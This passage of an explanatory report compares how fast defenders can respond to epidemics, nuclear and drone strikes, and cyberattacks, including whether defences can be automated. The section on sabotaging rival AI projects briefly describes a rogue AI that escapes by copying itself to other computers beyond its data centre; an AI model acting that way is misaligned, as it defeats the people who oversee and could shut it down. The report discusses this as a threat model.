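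The outbreak's speed was hard to judge at first. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) shows confirmed cases in Congo rising from 33 to 105 between the reports of 18 and 24 May, which would mean a doubling time of under 4 days. WHO warned against taking these numbers at face value, and more testing accounted for part of the rise in the following weeks.

The outbreak should have been controllable by Fraser and colleagues' criterion, because people with Ebola generally become infectious only once they have symptoms. But responders can isolate only patients they have found. WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, after four health workers had died within four days, and a laboratory identified the virus ten days later (WHO, 2026). The virus had probably been spreading for two months by then, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2026). Violence against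 health workers also hampered the response. WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people who were not being monitored as contacts.

### Defences that buy time

A delay of two months would be far worse with a faster disease. An outbreak that doubles every 3 days grows about a millionfold if it goes unnoticed for 60 days. Laboratories usually test a sample for particular diseases, so they may miss one that they aren't looking for. *Metagenomic sequencing* can shorten the delay by reading the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as city sewage. Software then searches the results for anything that is new or becoming more common.

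Testing sewage can reveal an infection before doctors do. In 2022, British scientists who were testing London's sewage for polio repeatedly found the virus, although no one had reported a case of paralysis. But finding an unfamiliar pathogen requires much more sequencing than finding a known one, and nobody has yet discovered a new pandemic by sequencing sewage.

An invented example shows how the cost of detection rises as the target gets earlier. Suppose that when 1% of a city has the disease, one in ten million genetic fragments in its sewage comes from the pathogen, and the laboratory needs 100 of these to be confident. It then has to read a billion fragments per sample. At $1 per million fragments, weekly samples from 100 cities cost about $5.2 million a year, not counting staff and transport. Detecting the disease when only 0.1% have it takes ten times as much reading and costs about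 $52 million a year. The response can then start 3.3 doublings, or ten days, earlier, when the outbreak is a tenth of the size.

Respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter the air, protect even against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask cuts the contaminants the wearer breathes in to a tenth. But most randomised trials among health workers have not found fewer infections with respirators than with ordinary surgical masks, perhaps because people took them off for part of the day or caught the disease at home.

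A disposable respirator costs roughly $1, and a reusable rubber one perhaps $40 with filters. For 50 million workers who can't stay at home, one disposable a day for 100 days would cost $5 billion, and one reusable respirator each would cost $2 billion. Few countries have bought enough. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

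Respirators are a standing defence only once workers have them. If distributing a stockpile takes two weeks, an outbreak that doubles every 3 days grows about 25-fold in the meantime. Workers who already have a respirator in a locker can put it on the same day.

Indoor air cleaning needs no decision once it is running. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of airborne particles is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and filters clean it another four times, people breathe in a third as many particles as with ventilation alone. Two portable filters at about $200 each can do this for a typical classroom, or about $16 per person for 25 people, plus electricity and replacement filters. Engineers have good measurements of how much these filters remove from the air, but there is much less evidence on how many infections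 they prevent in ordinary buildings. They also do little to protect two people talking face to face. Unlike a stockpile, they may recover part of their cost in normal years by reducing colds and flu.

Respirators and air cleaning can slow an outbreak much more together than either can alone. Suppose, as a guess, that air cleaning prevents 25% of transmission and respirators prevent 30% of what remains. In the earlier example, air cleaning alone lengthens the doubling time from 3 days to 5.6, and respirators alone lengthen it to 6.8. Using both lengthens it to 26 days, because together they bring the reproduction number close to 1, where small improvements have large effects. A partial measure can therefore look nearly useless when it is tested on its own.

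### A slow outbreak that nobody notices

People quickly notice a disease that kills within days, but HIV spread for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. The virus has since killed more than 40 million people.

In a growing epidemic, the number of people who have fallen ill reflects how many had been infected some time earlier. If cases double every 3 days and symptoms take 5 days to appear, there are about three infected people for every one who has fallen ill. If cases double every year and symptoms take 8 years, there are 256. The slow disease may therefore be widespread by the time a doctor notices the first unusual patient, and isolating the sick will make almost no difference.

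But after discovering the slow disease, the defender has far more time to respond. In 100 days, infections with the fast disease can double 33 times, while infections with the slow one grow by only about 21%. The main problem is therefore detecting it early, and sequencing is especially useful because it doesn't depend on symptoms. Discovery doesn't guarantee a cure, however. More than forty years of research have produced good treatments for HIV but no vaccine.

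A defender that prepares only for sudden outbreaks, with masks and emergency hospitals, would do badly against slow ones. Air cleaning wouldn't have helped against HIV either, because the virus doesn't spread through the air.

### Whether AI speeds up the defender as much as the attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting defenders to react in time. AI may help scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and drugs. It may also give attackers expertise they would otherwise lack, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule this out. One study the report cites suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

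Studies of how much AI helps novices have had mixed results, and some experts think the practical obstacles to an attack remain serious. The defensive benefits are uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most measures to make society more resilient would work against harms from AI.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks AI could significantly shorten the development of tests, treatments and vaccines. It cites tools that already help researchers design vaccines and find new uses for existing drugs. But in 2020, design took only two of the 326 days before the vaccine arrived, so instant design by AI would have saved only two days.

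AI would save more time if it improved the later steps. A trial of a more effective vaccine can finish sooner, because the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people becomes clear after fewer infections. A WHO representative said that the length of the trial in Congo depends on how well the vaccine works. Researchers could also use AI between outbreaks to design and test vaccines for whole families of viruses, so that less work remains when one of those viruses starts to spread. This, too, requires funding in years without outbreaks.

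AI may shorten an attacker's preparations, but the outbreak spreads through contact between people, which faster computing doesn't make more frequent. AI could therefore make attacks more frequent without shortening the harm time of any one of them, while a defender with the same tools would respond somewhat sooner. For reaction time alone, this favours the defender, unless AI also helps attackers cause outbreaks that are harder to detect or treat, which nobody can rule out.

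Most of the defender's remaining delays are in the steps that AI speeds up least. The body needs weeks to build immunity, and trials need volunteers who are at risk of infection. Regulators and ethics committees could work faster with AI if people trusted it enough. A better design tool would not have made Ervebo's trial in Congo start any sooner.

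## Missile, drone and nuclear strikes

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. A government can still organise a vaccine trial after an epidemic starts, but nothing it starts building after a missile launch will be ready before the missile lands. Strategists have therefore studied first strikes since the 1950s, including the possibility that fear of a first strike could cause one.

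### The fear of being struck first

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can feed on each other when both people calculate correctly. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives each side these payoffs:

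- nobody attacks: 1
- it attacks and the other side doesn't: *h*
- the other side attacks and it doesn't: −*h*
- both attack at the same time: 0

If *h* is less than 1, both sides prefer peace to victory. The first-strike advantage is *h* − (−*h*), or 2*h*.

Suppose there is a probability P that the other side attacks for no good reason. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − P*h* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − P)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

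P < 1 − *h*.

Each side can tolerate a risk of up to 50% if *h* is 0.5, but only 10% if *h* is 0.9.

Schelling concludes that fears don't escalate between calculating players who know these numbers. If P is below the limit for both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and both know this, so neither has anything to fear beyond P itself. If P is above the limit for even one side, both attack at once. A very small increase in P can therefore turn peace into certain war.

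The longer a confrontation lasts, the more likely the total risk is to cross the limit. Schelling has the two sides take turns and adds up the risk over all remaining turns. If the other side has a 5% chance of attacking irrationally at each turn and the limit is 50%, 13 turns are tolerable (49% in total) but 14 are not (51%).

Fears of attack can snowball when people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, but also between calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. For a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it sensibly adjusts its system to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. Its rival is now in more danger and makes the same adjustment. Whether these adjustments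 level off or keep escalating depends on how many extra false alarms each one causes.

However, good warning benefits both sides. If an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, the limit rises to 1 − Q*h*. With *h* at 0.8, it is 20% if surprise always works and 60% if it works half the time. A country may therefore gain by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system, because an enemy that feels safe has less reason to shoot first. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, adds that such cooperation with an enemy is compatible with a serious military policy.

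An attacker that values victory more than peace has an *h* above 1. It attacks even a harmless opponent if surprise is certain, but holds back if Q is low enough to bring Q*h* below 1. The 1% attacker has so little to lose that it would hold back only if Q were below 1%, and few alarm systems can make Q that low.

### When one side's hawkishness encourages the other's

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two countries that share a disputed territory. Each can challenge the other by demanding a larger share. If only one does, the other can give in or fight, and the challenger has a better chance of winning a fight because it moved first. If both challenge, they fight and neither has that advantage.

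The main result is that a country is more inclined to challenge a rival it expects to be aggressive when fighting causes small losses and the first-mover advantage is large, and less inclined otherwise. The table applies the model to invented numbers. The countries are equally strong and each holds half the territory. A share *x* of the territory is worth 2*x* − *x*², so half is worth 0.75 and the whole is worth 1. A lone challenger demands as much as the other country will concede.

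| Increase in the first mover's chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Gain from challenging if the rival also does | Gain if the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 40 percentage points | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Making a challenge also brings a penalty, such as sanctions, and each country knows only the size of its own. In the first row, a country with a penalty of 0.3 challenges only if it expects its rival to do the same, so its aggression comes from fear. In the second row, a country with a penalty of 0.2 challenges only if it expects its rival not to, so its aggression comes from a lack of fear. Reassuring the rival helps in the first row but may invite a challenge in the second.

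The model fits a seizure of land better than a missile attack, because in the model the other side has a chance to concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that if countries fear surprise attacks that lead straight to war, hawkishness could reinforce itself even when war is very destructive. The destructiveness of nuclear war is therefore not enough to rule out Schelling's problem.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that welfare is U-shaped, falling and then rising as technology increasingly favours the attacker. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst in the middle, where they need expensive armies to deter each other and any war is long and destructive. When attack is much easier, war is likely but short, and afterwards the winner no longer needs an army.

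Suppose two states have 100 units each. If defence is easy, each spends 5 on arms and keeps 95. If neither attack nor defence has a clear advantage, each spends 40 and keeps 60. If attack is easy, one state conquers the other in a war that destroys a fifth of their combined units, leaving 160, or 80 per original state.

The 80 is the average of 160 and zero, because the loser is eliminated in the model. That average would not reassure people whom the winner intends to kill. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution because leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Iraq in 1980 expected quick victories, but the wars lasted years.

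### Counting what survives

Whether a nuclear first strike benefits the attacker depends on how many weapons the victim has left. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in fixed launchers whose positions the attacker knows. The attacker aims two warheads at each launcher, and each warhead has an independent 90% chance of destroying it. Each launcher then has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of surviving. On average one of the 100 survives, and there is a 37% chance that none does.

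If each of its missiles carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire 200 missiles to destroy 99 enemy missiles, so it uses up its own force faster than the enemy's. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles are enough, and the smaller force wins the exchange. The attacker still needs a few more missiles in reserve if it wants to threaten anyone afterwards.

Missiles with many warheads are also tempting targets. If two countries each have 20 of them in fixed launchers, either can destroy nearly all of the other's by firing four. Each has a strong reason to fire first, even if both have the same weapons.

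If the country with 100 fixed launchers had another 20 that the attacker couldn't find, for example on submarines, it would have about 21 missiles left after the same strike and could retaliate. To save 20 more missiles using only fixed launchers, it would need 2,000 more launchers, assuming the attacker built enough warheads to keep aiming two at each.

The average of one survivor depends heavily on the warheads succeeding or failing independently. If the two warheads aimed at a launcher always succeed or fail together, perhaps because both use the same faulty map, ten launchers survive on average instead of one. An attacker can't easily discover such a fault beforehand, and nobody has tested a launch of hundreds of nuclear missiles at once.

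Elsewhere in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on disarmament. Suppose a treaty limits both sides to the same number of single-warhead missiles, each with a 50% chance of destroying one of the enemy's. Under a limit of 20, an attacker that fires everything leaves the victim 10 on average. If it has secretly built another 20, it leaves only 5. Under a limit of 200, the victim keeps 100, and 20 secret missiles reduce this only to 95. The higher limit allows more weapons but makes both surprise attack and cheating less useful.

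The US naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a similar calculation for warships, known as the salvo model. Lanchester's laws describe continuous fire, but missiles arrive in bursts. In the salvo model, the number of ships that one burst puts out of action is

(missiles fired − missiles shot down) / hits needed to disable a ship,

up to the number of ships present. Suppose two attacking ships fire ten missiles each, every defending ship can shoot down three, and one hit disables a ship.

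| Defending ships | Missiles that get through | Ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 7, taken by surprise | 20 | 0 |

Two extra ships turn total defeat into no losses, so size can matter a great deal, but only if the crews are ready when the missiles arrive. The launcher example is the same model with a defender that shoots nothing down. A larger fleet that shoots nothing down can lose here, though it would win easily under Lanchester's laws, where it has time to use its numbers.

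### Minutes to decide

A country that relies on fixed launchers can avoid losing its missiles by firing them before the enemy's arrive, but this leaves it very little time. Satellites can detect a launch within about a minute. Officers then have to check the alarm, reach the president and explain the options, and crews need time to receive the order and launch the missiles.

The exact times are secret or depend on circumstances, so this table's figures for checking and launching are only plausible guesses. The flight times are roughly those of a missile from another continent and one from a submarine near the coast.

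| Minutes | Distant launcher | Nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 12 |
| Checking the alarm and briefing the president | 12 | 12 |
| Sending the order and launching | 8 | 8 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | −8 |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A richer country can buy better satellites and faster communications, but these would not give its president much more time to decide.

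Missiles on submarines at sea remove the deadline, as long as the enemy can't find them. The president can wait until the alarm proves true or false, find out who attacked and retaliate the next day. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* for forces that can survive an attack and so don't have to be launched at the first alarm. In the timing test, the harm time for the ability to retaliate grows from half an hour to weeks.

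Somebody still has to be alive to give the order to retaliate. Britain deals with this by having each new prime minister write sealed letters to the submarine commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister makes the decision in advance, so nobody has to act quickly.

Hidden forces such as missile submarines protect a country only by persuading the enemy not to attack. They don't shoot down incoming missiles, so cities are no safer once an attack has begun. For deterrence to work, the enemy must have something to lose and believe that its victim will know whom to punish.

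### Ukraine's drone strike of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers at their airfields. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), Ukrainian intelligence said it hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to the bases and operated them remotely. Alfaro's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* reports that the preparations took 18 months. This figure comes from a technology news site and needs better confirmation, but CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) also describes the attack as long-planned.

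Pilots steered the drones using onboard cameras, and The Cipher Brief says the operation still relied heavily on human direction. Alfaro mentions AI software for drones that lost their signal. The attack was fast because the drones started close to their targets, so it would be a poor example of machines acting faster than people can decide.

Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases and reports that the strike on one, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way. A similar accident a week earlier could have alerted the Russians.

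The losses are in dispute. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, and CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives a figure of more than 40 destroyed. Independent counts are much lower:

- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 hit in drone footage.
- Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* estimates that the strike destroyed about a dozen.
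- bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) cites US officials who counted 11 strategic bombers.

Some of the gap comes from counting damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones, or all aircraft instead of just bombers. The number of destroyed aircraft is probably between 11 and 23. Ukraine's security service said 41 bombers would be about a third of the fleet, so 11 would be about 9%. The strike did great damage for its cost but came nowhere near disarming Russia, which kept most of its bombers and the land- and sea-based nuclear missiles that the drones never threatened.

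Russia had almost no time to react on the day of the attack. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour from a truck 5 kilometres away arrives in three minutes. If the preparations really took 18 months, nearly all of Russia's chances to stop the attack came before the drones took off. Despite the attacker's dilemma, Ukraine apparently completed its preparations unnoticed.

### Drones that don't get through

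In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". A few years later, radar helped Britain win the Battle of Britain. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) asked whether people are now making Baldwin's mistake about drones. They studied the engineering of radar and air defence and concluded that current large drones have no general advantage against a country with modern, connected air defences.

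Flying low gives a drone only limited protection from radar. Because the earth is curved, a radar on the ground can detect an aircraft at 10 kilometres altitude from more than 400 kilometres away, but one at 200 metres from only 80 kilometres. A typical large drone cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour and carries missiles with a range of about 10 kilometres. Even at 200 metres, it must fly within the radar's view for 70 kilometres, or 14 minutes, before it can shoot. A radar on a mountain or an aircraft detects it sooner. Small size doesn't reduce the detection range by much, and operators can reset radars that ignore slow objects.

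Calcara and colleagues are less certain whether attackers can succeed by sending so many drones that the defences run out of ammunition. The Russian Pantsir system can fire 750 rounds before reloading, but at its full rate it uses them up in only 18 seconds. But defenders can add guns, and cheap drones can't easily carry both a heavy bomb and enough fuel for a long flight. Calcara and colleagues leave open whether future swarms will favour the attacker.

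The study covers only drones over 600 kilograms. It excludes smaller ones because their short range and light bombs limit them to local effects. Ukraine overcame the short range by using trucks to carry its drones past the border, and a light bomb can destroy a parked bomber full of fuel. The study is compatible with Ukraine's attack because large drones have to cross a defended border in view of radar, while Ukraine's small drones took off behind it.

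Defences against small drones are improving. The Cipher Brief describes a test in August 2025 in which an American microwave weapon, Leonidas, disabled 49 drones at once. But the weapon works only at short range and can damage friendly electronics. An American exercise in March 2025 also found that nearly 500 military sites lacked clear rules on when they could shoot. With three minutes' warning, an officer who has to telephone for permission may get it too late to use the weapon. Aircraft shelters avoid this problem because they are always in place.

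### Whether AI could find the hidden forces

Hidden launchers only help a defender if the attacker can't find them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, or find mobile launchers on land. They also suggest that it might improve missile defence enough to stop whatever the victim had left, or confuse the victim with elaborate deceptions. The paper doesn't estimate how likely these developments are or when they might happen.

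To see how much better the attacker's search would have to become, suppose the attacker finds each of the 20 hidden launchers with some probability and aims two warheads at every one it finds.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Hidden launchers left on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 |
| 50% | 10.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.4 |

If an attacker finds half of a defender's 20 submarine-based missiles, the remaining ten are probably enough to deter any government that cares about its cities. The attacker must also find all the submarines at about the same time, because they move and the first explosion alerts the rest. But a new sensor that can detect one submarine may detect every submarine of the same type, so the number of missiles that would survive an attack could fall from 20 to almost none within a year without the defender knowing.

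Better sensors and data processing make drones easier to shoot down, but they could also make submarines easier to find. A country might therefore become safer from drone attacks while losing the hidden reserve its submarines provide.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, are more worried about how slowly the reserve can change. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI lets a rival find a weakness in two years, and the defender needs 11 years to replace its submarines, the replacements would arrive nine years after the weakness was found.

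As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a rival would keep one secret. They suggest guarding against correlated failure by preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats all of them. They admit that this could also start a dangerous arms race, an example of the security dilemma.

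### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries stop a rival before it has the AI that could do any of this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If a country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly sabotage the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and bomb it only as a last resort.

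Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also disrupt it during construction. Each country should therefore expect any bid for dominance to fail and decide not to make one. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments say clearly what they would attack and why, put data centres far from cities, and let others inspect them. They also want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

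Critics object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while it is much harder to tell from outside when an AI project has become dangerous. Even good intelligence goes out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI does its own research and fits ten years of progress into one. A spy's report that is three months old would then be out of date by two and a half years of ordinary progress. Sabotage also needs a positive response margin, and nobody knows the harm time.

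Another objection is that the effects of sabotage may not last. A company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, whereas destroying a city does permanent damage. If the delay is short, the rival has to attack repeatedly and risk retaliation each time. A country that expects sabotage may also hide its project or spread it over many sites, which makes its rivals more suspicious and their intelligence worse.

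The most serious difficulty is that the plan asks governments to strike first. Generous and colleagues fear that a lead of only a few months in AI could bring a military advantage large enough that rivals would attack each other's AI infrastructure. They don't know how the victim would respond. A nuclear power that regards its data centres as essential to its defence might treat the sabotage as the start of a war. Clear thresholds would reduce this risk, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but governments have to agree on them before a crisis.

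MAIM still has an advantage over waiting for a finished weapon, because a slow attack on a data centre could prevent a fast one later. It is most useful against a government that can see the threat and wants to keep what it has. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a rogue AI, because the AI may not share a government's incentives, and once it has copied itself to other computers, destroying the data centre where it began would be too late.

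## Whether the defence can safely be automated

If people take too long to decide, the defender can let machines respond without asking them. In the worked example at the start, removing the 30-minute decision was enough for the defender to respond in time. But a machine that needs no permission can act on a false alarm before anybody can stop it, and some of these mistakes are much harder to correct than others.

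### Approving a response in advance

Many companies already automate some of their responses to intruders. A program on each computer looks for suspicious behaviour, such as changing hundreds of files per second. If it finds enough, it cuts every network connection except the one to the security team, which can examine the computer and reconnect it within minutes. Managers approve the rule beforehand, much as Schwartau advised in the 1990s, so nobody has to approve each case.

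ExecutiveBiz reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton recommends such rules for isolating compromised computers, blocking malicious traffic and revoking suspicious access. Booz Allen also wants managers to decide in advance who has authority over these actions and how much disruption they will accept. Both Booz Allen and ReliaQuest, the source of the earlier comparison between 16 hours by hand and 4 minutes by machine, sell cyber defence.

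Independent measurements of containment times are scarce. The nearest equivalent is probably a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished in August 2025. The competing AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, compared with the 43 days that organisations typically need. However, the contest measured patching, not containment, and no intruder was active at the time.

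Speed also had a drawback in Balassone and colleagues' matches between AI agents. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only three were decided by a successful theft of the files that served as prizes. In the other eight, the team whose service had stayed up more reliably won. The researchers had forbidden the attacking agents to overload services, so the defending agents probably caused much of the disruption.

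### A thousand false alarms for every attack

Suppose an automatic defence checks a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and wrongly raises the alarm for one event in a million. Even this low error rate produces one false alarm a day. If a real attack comes once every 1,000 days and the defence always detects it, there are 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, so an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

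An automatic response is still worth having if

false alarms per real attack × cost of a false alarm < loss prevented per real attack.

If each false alarm isolates a laptop and an employee loses an hour of work worth $60, false alarms cost the company $60,000 per real attack. That is worthwhile if it prevents a $1 million theft. If each alarm launched a weapon, the same defence would start a war by mistake every day. Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, there would be one mistaken launch for every justified one.

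Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if they fail independently. If each wrongly flags one event in a million, both would flag the same harmless event about once in a trillion events, or once in 2,700 years at a million events a day. But if both use the same faulty data, the second detector adds no protection against the resulting errors.

The defender also has to know the false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the defender needs to observe three billion harmless events without a false alarm, which takes more than eight years at a million events a day. A security company that watches millions of computers can collect such data quickly, but nobody can do so for nuclear attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have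 to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones.

The calculation also assumes false alarms are accidental, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) compares this to an autoimmune disease. If a defence quarantines any computer that behaves suspiciously, an attacker can make the security team's own computers look suspicious and lock the defenders out. Allowing a defence to do more by itself therefore makes it more useful to anyone who can manipulate it.

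One precaution is to cap the number of computers the defence can isolate without a person's approval. A company with 10,000 computers might set the cap at 100 an hour. One false alarm a day would never reach it, and someone who tricked the defence could get at most 100 computers isolated before a person looked. But the cap could do harm in a real emergency. NotPetya reached about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds, and a defence that isolated computers just after infection could have reached the cap within the first minute.

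Another precaution is to have a more capable AI check each alarm. Withers warns that defenders may not be able to afford to run the best models everywhere, while an attacker can concentrate the same models on one target. Assuming each check costs one cent, checking a million events a day costs $10,000 a day. If a cheap filter passes on only the 1,000 most suspicious events, the checks cost $10 a day, but the better model never sees an attack that the filter missed.

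### The missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass the report up the chain of command, according to Rodriguez's introduction to a podcast interview with Scharre. He reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

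Petrov doubted the warning for a reason that was not built into the system. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles. It is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to launch.

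The episode is good evidence against connecting a warning system directly to weapons, but weaker evidence that a person in Petrov's position makes the system safe. Horowitz describes *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own, and cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. Those with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

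Something similar happened in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from enemy. Withers adds that operators lose their skills when a machine does most of the work, yet they have to take over when it fails. Keeping a person in charge might therefore give a country little protection.

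### The flash crash and the trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the US market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the share market). The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

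Some researchers dispute how much of the crash that one program caused, but how the crash stopped is clearer. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Many individual shares, which trade on other exchanges, kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

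In June 2010, regulators began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average. But on 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 trading halts, which made it harder to work out what some investment funds were worth.

The halts are an example of automation that gives people time. A machine triggers the pause within a fraction of a second, because no person could react that fast, but people can use the pause to decide what to do next. A mistaken halt interrupts trading for five minutes. The halts also depend on exchanges that can stop all trading at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards.

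### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small file to the Windows computers it protects, to help detect a new attack technique. The program that read the file needed 21 pieces of information but received 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

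CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, but this did not repair the computers it had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The company needed six days to get 97% of its monitoring programs running again. Whether a response can be reversed therefore depends partly on whether the means of reversing it still work after a mistake.

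The company tested full updates of its program in stages, and customers could delay them. It sent recognition files to everyone at once, because a new attack might arrive at any time, and relied on an automatic checker to catch errors. The checker had a fault and let this file through. A broadcast can overtake an attack that spreads by doubling, as the simple model showed, but it delivers a faulty file just as quickly as a good one.

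CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages too. If it had sent this one to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for that hour. The delay would matter little against attackers who need a day to exploit a flaw, but a great deal against a worm as fast as Slammer.

Withers expects defenders to face growing pressure to act quickly. Attackers can study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes, then attack computers that haven't installed it. This has usually taken them days or weeks, but AI could make it much quicker, which would push defenders to install patches automatically as soon as they appear. Doing so would expose their computers to more faulty updates like CrowdStrike's.

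### Flash wars

Scharre worries that automated defences could react to each other as the trading programs did in 2010. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a possible "flash war", in which machines interact so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy, he adds that regulators can halt trading in a share if its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no such fail-safes.

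Suppose two countries have systems that answer every attack with one 20% stronger. After an accidental first attack, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as that attack, and the fiftieth is about 9,000 times as strong. If a person has to approve each reply and takes a day, fifty replies take about seven weeks, which gives the two governments time to talk. If each reply takes a second, the same exchange is over in less than a minute.

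Whether an exchange escalates depends on both countries' rules. If one answers each blow with one 20% stronger and the other with one 30% weaker, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, and the exchange dies out. A country could also build its own circuit breaker by requiring a person's approval after, say, three automatic replies. This would end a flash war that began by accident, but in a deliberate attack it would stop the country's weapons from firing while the enemy kept shooting.

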